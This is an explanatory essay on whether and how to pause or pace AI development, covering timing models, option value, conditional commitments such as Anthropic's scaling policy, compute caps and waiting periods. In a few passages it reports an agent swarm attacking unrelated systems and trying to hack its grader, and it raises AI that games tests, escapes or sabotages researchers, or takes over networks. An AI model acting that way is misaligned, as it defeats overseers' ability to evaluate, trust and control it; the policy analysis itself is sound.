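| Mortality during the pause | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
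|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles to 1/20 a year | 2.9 months | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Stays at 1/40 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400 | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years |
| Falls to 1/1,400, with 1.5% discounting instead of 3% | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

Lower mortality lengthens most of the pauses, and the effect is much larger for people who discount the future less. Bostrom suggests that it might make sense to wait 50 years for general AI even before mortality falls, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. Roughly as many people would die in those 50 years as now die in less than ten.

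Bostrom thinks mortality is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly around the time general AI becomes possible. New medicines need clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world, whereas AI systems just short of general AI could spread the means to make bioweapons or help trigger a major war. Commenting on Bostrom's post of the paper, one reader objected that he never estimates the likelihood of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom agreed that advances in longevity medicine would make the ideal wait longer, and added that AI short of superintelligence might speed them up. He took this as a further reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

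### Models of economic growth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) models how long a society should run a dangerous AI. Each year it runs, the AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should switch the AI off. That point comes when the value of a year of life, divided by yearly consumption per person, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times yearly consumption per person.

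With a 1% annual risk, the ratio can rise from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption in which each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1), society should run the AI for only 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%. With a 2% annual risk, society should not run the AI, because the ratio would already be above its limit of 5.

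Longer lives change the result more than greater wealth does. In a second version, Jones treats the danger as a one-off risk when society adopts AI. With the higher risk aversion, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. If AI also halved mortality, the limit for 10% growth would rise to 29%. Jones says that in the model, the death of 10% of the population is equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would be more cautious about extinction. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI until its risks have fallen, so his cutoffs apply once waiting can no longer reduce the risk.

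A 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a stronger case for speed. As Bostrom summarizes it, humanity may be living through a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth might raise the danger in the short run but improve the chance of long-run survival by shortening this period. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) develop the argument in *Existential Risk and Growth*, arguing that if any risky technology already exists, stagnation is not safe, and the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

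This is an economic version of the no-zero-risk objection, and it does not by itself support racing to general AI. In a 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. They accept that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself adds to the danger. Companies racing to build general AI are speeding up one technology, and critics believe that their haste makes it more dangerous. A society could instead grow quickly in medicine, energy and defence while taking longer over superintelligence.

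### An unknown rate of safety progress

Every waiting time above depends on how fast safety research lowers AI risk, and nobody knows that rate. Suppose planners facing a 0.1% background hazard expect the risk to fall at 10% a year and wait 30 years to bring it down from 20% to 1%. If the true rate is 3%, the risk at launch will be about 8%, and the best wait would have been 61 years. The stopping rule can still help if planners keep updating their estimates of both the risk and the rate of progress instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from a model with safety tests, in which the best plan depends on the test results.

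The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a model of an AI company around this uncertainty. He notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. His scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan infers the productivity of safety research from the group's judgement that a regime of safety assessments would cut the risk to 40%, so his numbers follow from the group's judgements rather than from measurements.

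Gan calculates the value of a month's pause as the safety knowledge gained in that month, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger of operating the current AI system for another month. At the start of the period, the current system is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so pausing is valuable. With the usual amount of safety research, pausing stops being worthwhile after about 16 months, because by then the current system is dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

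This is a partial check on Bostrom's preference for late pauses. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause that moves research computing power into safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if it starts at the beginning, and no later start does better. This holds even if safety research becomes three times as productive as AI improves. A clearly later start, after about nine months, is best only if half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, and even then it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than starting at once.

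The two results concern different stages, since Gan's period ends at roughly the point where Bostrom's pause would begin. But Gan includes a risk that Bostrom's basic model leaves out. Bostrom places all of the AI risk at launch, so a finished system waiting in a laboratory adds none. If such a system could escape or sabotage the work of the people studying it, a late pause would be less attractive.

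### Many decision-makers and many launches

The models also give the decision to a single planner. Real decision-makers face different hazards and so would choose different dates. Under Binder's rule, a government that saw a 1% annual chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war would launch once AI risk fell to 9%. If the risk started at 20%, the government would wait about eight years, compared with 30 for humanity as a whole. The choice also depends on age. With safety improving at 10% a year, Bostrom's formula for years of life gives a launch threshold of about 48% risk for someone who expects to live ten more years and 13% for someone who expects to live 60.

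Competition limits the wait as well. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading developer whose rival is six months behind and would need about a year to catch up. In this model, the leader can pause alone for about 12 months before the rival overtakes it. That is long enough for some of Bostrom's shorter pauses but much shorter than the 30 years in the worked example. Competition can also change the risk itself. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the danger depends partly on market structure and institutions, because these shape how developers divide their effort between speed and safety. A planner cannot assume that AI risk will fall at 10% a year if competing companies have little reason to do the work that lowers it.

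Finally, Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence could arrive through many gradual advances and deployments rather than a single launch, and expects his main conclusions to hold in that case too. In Gan's model of gradual development, some of the danger comes from each advance in capability and is the same however slowly developers make it. The rest comes from operating AI systems at each level of capability and grows with the time spent there, so slowing down without learning anything would raise the total risk.

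Gradual development also means waiting need not apply to all AI at once. In Gan's full-speed scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three of its 18 months. A government could allow the earlier, safer advances and hold back the most dangerous ones.

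## Development that proceeds only if conditions are met

Most of the timing models treat waiting as a way to make AI safer, but waiting can also reveal how dangerous a system already is. Conditional development makes use of this by requiring specified evidence or safeguards before developers take a risky step, such as training or releasing a more capable system.

A six-month pause, a permanent ban and a conditional ban on building superintelligence would all stop the same work on the first day, but they differ in what would allow it to start again. The pause ends on a set date, whatever researchers have found by then. No finding could lift the permanent ban, while the conditional ban would end once certain tests were passed.

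In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI developer Anthropic, names three abilities that safe development requires: safety progress, risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous a step is) and capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). A conditional policy needs both evaluation and restraint, because developers must be able to tell whether the condition is met and hold back if it isn't.

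### The value of keeping an option open

Two papers published in 1974 explain why waiting for information can be worth more than a simple comparison of averages suggests. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether society should preserve or develop a natural area when development is irreversible and its environmental costs are uncertain. If society preserves the land this year, it can still develop it next year, when it knows more. Claude Henry, working separately, showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages choose irreversible actions too often. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra worth of keeping a choice open. It exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk, as long as the step is irreversible and waiting may bring information that changes the decision.

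A hypothetical case shows how this applies to AI. Let life with safe AI be worth 1, life without AI 0.3, and extinction 0. AI is safe with probability 0.8 and lethal with probability 0.2. Launching now has an expected value of 0.8 and abstaining has a value of 0.3, so anyone who considered only those two options would launch.

Now suppose that humanity can wait, learn whether the AI is safe, and launch it only if it is. Waiting loses a share *d* of safe AI's value, because its benefits arrive later and some people die before they come. This policy is worth

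0.8(1 − *d*) + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.86 − 0.8*d*,

which is more than 0.8 if *d* is below 7.5%. If tests catch only half of lethal systems, humanity launches the other half and dies, so the policy is worth 0.83 − 0.8*d* and *d* must be below 3.75%. The last column of the table shows what each policy is worth if waiting loses 5% of AI's value.

| Policy | Value | Value if *d* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.80 | 0.80 |
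| Never launch | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 0.80 − 0.8*d* | 0.76 |
| Wait for tests that catch every lethal system | 0.86 − 0.8*d* | 0.82 |
| Wait for tests that catch half of them | 0.83 − 0.8*d* | 0.79 |

A fixed delay that neither teaches anything nor makes AI safer is always worse than launching now. Tests improve on that by letting humanity keep life without AI when the system turns out to be lethal. In general, waiting wins if

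*d* < *pcv* / (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability that AI is lethal, *c* is the share of lethal systems that tests catch, and *v* is the value of life without AI relative to life with safe AI.

The limit on *d* depends heavily on *v*. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, *v* is only about 0.03 (40 years of life without superintelligence against 1,400 with it). At that value, with perfect tests and a 20% chance that AI is lethal, the limit on *d* falls from 7.5% to 0.7%. People who expect that much from superintelligence would give up very little of the benefit to learn whether it is lethal.

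The length of wait these limits allow depends on the risks people face in the meantime. If *v* is 0.3 and the only risk is a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, which threatens humanity with or without AI, perfect tests would justify a wait of up to 72 years. If the risk is instead the 2.5% annual hazard of individual death, the limit is under three years.

### How far waiting and rushing are asymmetric

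The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, that there is "an enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing". In his view, almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards of superintelligence if humanity waits until it can build it in a way that is guaranteed to be safe, whereas everyone could die if humanity rushes. Aguirre acknowledges that waiting would delay cures for disease and calls this "a real cost".

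He is right that extinction is permanent and that a delay can end, but people who die during a delay won't live to see it end. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 620 million over ten years, which is roughly one in 13 of the people now alive. Over 50 years, most of today's adults would die. "Almost everyone" is therefore fair if the wait is a few years, or if it refers to all the generations who might ever live, but not if it refers to the present population during a long moratorium.

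Aguirre's condition is also very demanding. He uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure, along with a reason to believe it. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof that the system has some property, such as always allowing a human to shut it down. Keep The Future Human describes such proofs as feasible now for quite short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend them to much more complex ones. The asymmetry is a strong reason to wait while that work is advancing, but a weaker one if it stalls.

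### A launch decided by repeated tests

Bostrom models a decision-maker who has general AI but doesn't know how dangerous it is. Its initial chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Safety work lowers the risk, quickly at first and then slowly, and researchers run a new test each time the remaining risk falls by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk at the time of a test has a 30% chance of failing it.

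By the first test, safety work has reduced the average risk from 50% to 40%. Dangerous systems pass less often than safe ones, so a pass lowers the decision-maker's estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The decision-maker updates the estimate after every test and keeps choosing between launching and continuing to work.

The best plan is therefore a policy that makes the launch depend on test results instead of fixing a date. It usually leads to a launch within a year or two, but repeated test failures delay it further. Compared with the best fixed pause under the same uncertainty, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The overall gains are small, which Bostrom attributes partly to the tests being infrequent and insensitive. They can separate terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably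 distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

Bostrom makes the timing of tests depend on safety progress because he expects researchers to learn how to test a system as they learn how to make it safer. Tests therefore become rare once progress slows. On his schedule, the first two come within about seven months and the third after 18 to 20 months. The next ones are two to four years apart, and the gap grows to 11 years once safety work removes only 2% of the risk each year. A cautious decision-maker who wanted the system to pass several more tests could wait decades.

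The model also assumes that each result depends only on the system's true risk and on chance. A system with a steady 50% risk would pass three such tests in a row only one time in eight. If the tests all missed the same problems, so that a system that passed one would pass them all, that system would pass all three half the time. A capable AI might also recognize a test and behave well until it was over. Finally, the model assumes that the decision-maker always acts on the results. Bostrom stresses that tests are of little use if the people in charge are unwilling or unable to do so.

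### If-then commitments

AI companies have adopted conditions of their own, known as if-then commitments. If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, then the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and these frameworks also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

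A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds if it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards required at this threshold include filters that block dangerous requests and measures to prevent theft of the model. Under the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

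Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the more careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates measures Anthropic would take regardless of its competitors from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry but would not adopt alone.

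Anthropic still commits to delaying development under some conditions. If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and its own precautions fall short of theirs. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Both commitments depend on the competition as well as the model's danger, so neither applies to a dangerous model if the race is close and some rivals cannot make such an argument.

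The change was smaller in practice than it looked. The old policy already had a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, and Williams and Freund had thought a pause unlikely anyway. They also say the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force the company to stop. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

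A company could instead pause first and make only the length of the pause conditional. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that a leading company stop capability research, move its staff to safety and product work, and resume training if its rivals don't follow. He doubts that a promise to pause once others do would be easier to obtain, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies seldom do.

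In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that the company would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). This condition is much weaker than the commitment that Anthropic dropped, because a company can fail to show that its next model is safe without concluding that safe AI is impossible.

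### A prohibition with conditions for lifting it

Company frameworks let development continue until a model reaches a threshold, so work may go on while the model's abilities are uncertain. The Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, reverses this default. Its prohibition would stay in force while safety was uncertain, and would be lifted only once there was both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

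Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could still refuse it, perhaps because of its effects on work or on who holds power. The second condition resembles Häggström's demand for the agreement of a solid majority of humanity. In the organizers' US poll, 5% of respondents supported the status quo, according to *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

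The Statement does not specify how much agreement counts as a consensus, how to measure public support, or who would decide that both conditions hold. Short declarations meant to attract many signatures normally omit such details, but a law would need them. The first condition, a consensus on safety, is clearly unmet at present, because surveyed AI researchers are too divided over the chance of an extremely bad outcome.

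### What a passed test proves

Tests can miss danger, and a passed test can make people overconfident. In the worked case, suppose tests catch half of the lethal systems and never fail a safe one. Passing then lowers the chance that a system is lethal from 20% to 11%. To lower it to 1%, the tests would have to catch about 96% of lethal systems.

Launching a system after imperfect tests is still better than launching it without any, as long as the tests don't take too long. But the tests are harmful if people launch a system because it passed when they would otherwise have held it back. A conditional policy should therefore set a limit on the risk that remains after testing, instead of treating a pass as proof of safety.

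### Who decides whether the conditions hold

Most current conditions are too vague to settle a dispute over whether they have been met. Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely, and concedes that actors may differ greatly in their views of good risk assessment. The company found its earlier lists of required controls too rigid, because nobody can yet specify which tests or safeguards future models will need. Flexible conditions reduce the risk of requiring the wrong things, but they leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them.

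At Anthropic, that is mostly the company itself. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors posing similar risks. Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund compare the arrangement to a student grading its own homework. (By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times.)

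Defenders of conditional development reply that governments can make the decision instead of developers. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties determine which safety arguments are adequate. Amodei has proposed mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organizations, evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as employees, and a government power to block training or deployment. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, supports these measures but expects the judgement calls to be contested no matter who makes them, because risk assessment is still immature.

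Regulators would also have to check that a company had stopped development after failing the conditions. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that the company could continue on computers the auditors don't know about. Nearly every conditional proposal therefore needs a way to verify how much computing power a company has and what it uses that power for.

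### Conditions that nobody ever meets

A temporary stop could become permanent without anyone choosing it. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could go wrong, warning that a moratorium might become a "de facto permaban" or that governments might keep extending it.

Suppose, in the worked case, that waiting does no harm, that tests catch every lethal system, and that humanity has a probability *f* of never launching an AI that is in fact safe. The policy is then worth 0.86 − 0.56*f*, which is less than launching now is worth if *f* is above about 11%. If AI were as likely to be lethal as safe, the policy would still be better than launching now with *f* as high as 43%. The risk of a permanent stop is therefore a serious objection for people who think AI is probably safe, but a weaker one for those who think it is extremely dangerous.

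The AI researcher Katja Grace thinks that *f* is low. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) argues that forever is a long time, and that people are unlikely to forget about a technology if it is as good as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. Her argument is convincing about humanity's long-run future, but less reassuring for people alive today, for whom a 60-year stop might as well be permanent.

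### Braking before the cliff

Some people who want AI development to slow down oppose relying on such conditions. A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before it can deploy the model. If the auditors are not convinced, the company must halt development. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues that this approach would slow development too late and would probably fail to stop dangerous models.

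Westover argues that even with a perfect test for whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, blocking only harmful deployments would be a mistake. Thieves could steal an undeployed model or the methods for building it. A company that promises to stop later is also harder to believe than one that stops now, and a sudden halt near the point of danger might leave too little time for an international agreement. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects.

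No such box exists. Westover writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements that lack a principled basis while under strong pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on much as before, now with official approval. Bostrom, who is much more willing to accept AI risk, has a similar worry about badly designed regulation, which he calls "safety theater". Westover's lesser objections are that regulators could favour some companies over others and that a pause could last too long, delaying AI's benefits or letting an adversary get ahead.

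The magic-box argument is strongest against conditions that apply only to deployment. A government could also set conditions for training a model or using it inside the company, including security against theft. The lack of a reliable way to judge safety is a harder problem. A regulator could refuse approval whenever the evidence is unclear, but Westover argues that commercial and political pressure would push it toward approval.

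Westover wants restraint to begin before anyone has settled how to assess the risk. Possible measures include limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research and a six-month wait before they use new models for that research. The longer-term aim is an international ban, but a conditional one that would last until there is a science of how to build powerful AI safely.

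## Slowing development within one country

Public debate about slowing AI is only a few years old. In December 2022, Katja Grace argued in an essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that people worried about AI had dismissed the idea too quickly. She pointed to other technologies that societies had held back despite their apparent value. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but none of the leading companies did.

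### Pacing and pausing

By 2026 the discussion had largely moved from pausing to pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume from a worse position. He describes pacing as choosing to go faster when security and institutions are keeping up and slower when they are not. Daniel Eth, quoted in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

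The boundary between pacing and pausing is blurred. The AI Futures Project counts any policy that delays AI above a given level of capability as pacing, and the simplest option it lists is a temporary pause. Leicht complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents can attack proposals nobody has made and supporters can promise benefits that would never arrive.

### Amodei's two essays

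Dario Amodei, the most prominent advocate of pacing, is chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say how to use the extra time. He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

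Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, since about the summer of 2026, AI has greatly sped up work on the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was minor, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

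He proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Second, companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' support, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

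The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared in November 2026. In it Amodei argues that the danger of AI depends on how people build it and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll, so they have to decide how to build it as well as whether to. He concedes that the risk can never be exactly zero but believes that good choices can make it very small. This answers people who argue for racing on the grounds that no option is free of risk. If haste raises the risk, a good reason to build AI is not enough to justify building it at full speed.

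The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), objects that Amodei asserts this optimistic view without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, but doubts that competent management and moderate caution are enough to make superintelligence safe. He adds that when Anthropic races in order to set a good example, it also encourages other companies to race.

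Amodei wants US legislation to rest on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed organizations test the models.
3. Evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without human involvement.
5. The government paces the frontier as a whole.

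For the speed limit, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait. For overall pacing, he favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

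Anthropic has taken two small steps to slow its own development. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and improve its alignment work. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, calls the wait an experiment, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it could grow.

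### How each measure saves time

During a waiting period, the company's researchers can keep working with the previous model, so the delay to their research depends on how much faster the new model would have made them. Suppose a new model would speed up research by 25%. In a 14-day wait, the researchers would do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model, so the wait delays the company by 2.8 days. Over six generations of models, the delays add up to about 17 days. If each model instead doubled the speed of research, they would add up to 42 days.

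Waiting periods therefore have the most effect when AI is improving itself fastest. The AI Futures Project sees this as a political advantage, since people who doubt that self-improvement will be rapid should expect little burden from the rule. Waiting periods also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own goals. The group has suggested a much longer lag than Amodei's, with companies using only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

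A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on such research and 19% on serving customers. Under the cap, research gets 19% and customers get 51%, with most of the rest going to misuse monitoring and safety work. Research slows because the company can run fewer experiments and smaller training runs, but the company still earns money from its chips.

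To verify a cap, the company would log every job its chips run, sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. The sorting is difficult because many projects improve both safety and capabilities. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish their safety research, so that a company that secretly used its safety allocation to improve its products would have to share the results with its competitors.

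A cap on AI R&D compute takes effect at once, whereas a deployment lag (a waiting period before deployment) does little until AI performs much of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, rates caps as equal to or slightly better than lags and recommends combining them if politics allows.

Delaying a training run slows development the least. A six-week delay holds back one model's pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns from an enormous body of data. But researchers keep running experiments during those weeks, and they can build what they discover into the postponed run.

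### How much time the measures would buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of Amodei's measures. The table combines those results with Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
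| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

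Lifland's figures for the 60–90-day wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid some of the waiting by improving its models in small steps. The figures for the 14-day wait assume that companies keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress, which Anthropic has not promised to do. The estimate for the compute cap also assumes a start in January 2027. All of Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and he thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect of the training delay.

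The results also depend on how much AI is already accelerating research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will be able to replace all human AI researchers in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecast earlier after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of that range, waiting periods would gain less time but would also be less necessary.

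Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may fairly describe what Anthropic gave up, but the modelled gain for everyone else is two or three days of extra time. A company that delays a training run on its own sacrifices a lot for very little extra time, which is a good reason to prefer rules that bind all its domestic competitors.

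### The White House accord

The closest thing the US has to a common standard is voluntary and does not limit the speed of development. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight.

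The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The external auditors could become useful for pacing, since any limit on the speed of development needs someone to check compliance. But a company could follow all four layers and still develop general AI as fast as its computing power allowed.

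### What to do with the extra time

Amodei now has an answer to the question he thought unanswerable in 2023. Current models are capable enough that their failures are informative, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well. He believes that another year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. By the forecasts above, a compute cap might provide a year, but his own proposal of a 60–90-day wait would not, a criticism Gould and Bostock also make.

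Companies could also use the time to improve security. The AI Futures Project warns that US companies cannot yet keep determined foreign governments from stealing their models, so if a company races to a dangerous capability, others may steal it almost immediately. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would spend it setting up a more durable policy.

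Some of the safety benefit of slowing development can be achieved without slower progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can move computing power into safety research from either customers or capabilities research, with limits on how much service customers lose and how long any capability is delayed. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller, without delaying capabilities. Within those limits, also cutting capabilities research improves the result by no more than one percentage point. In Gan's earlier paper, a full 12-month pause devoted to safety work cut the same 75% to 15%. Safety research seems to gain a good deal from extra computing power, but large reductions in risk also need time.

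Even short delays look worthwhile when weighed against background extinction risk. In the hypothetical case from the timing models, AI risk starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year, while background extinction risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting two months lowers AI risk by about 0.33 percentage points and adds about 0.02 points of background risk. The reduction is small, but it is about 20 times the added background risk.

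### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists ways a pause could go wrong, several of which could arise within one country. The pause could come too early, turn into safety theatre, build up a hardware overhang, or push AI development into the military.

One objection to slowing down before AI is dangerous is that a country may waste money and public patience that it will need later. The AI Futures Project accepts part of this objection. Most of the delay from a fixed compute cap comes while AI is still relatively weak, but time is worth more later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI can help with safety research. The project's members disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now, but they all want to begin it by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and to test moderate measures immediately.

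They worry mainly that waiting could mean missing the right moment. A government might change its mind, or might not agree that AI had reached the milestone until AI had already passed more dangerous ones. Early practice would also teach regulators how to pace development competently. The objection that it is too early to act was strong in 2023, but it is much weaker if AI might take over AI research within about a year.

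Any rule that relies on judgement risks becoming safety theatre, as Westover argues of safety cases. Compliance with limits on computing power or the age of a model is harder to fake because auditors can count hours and months. Companies could still cheat by hiding work or training models to do badly on capability tests. Dean and Larsen concede in a supplement to their proposal that basic audits would not be robust enough, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade them.

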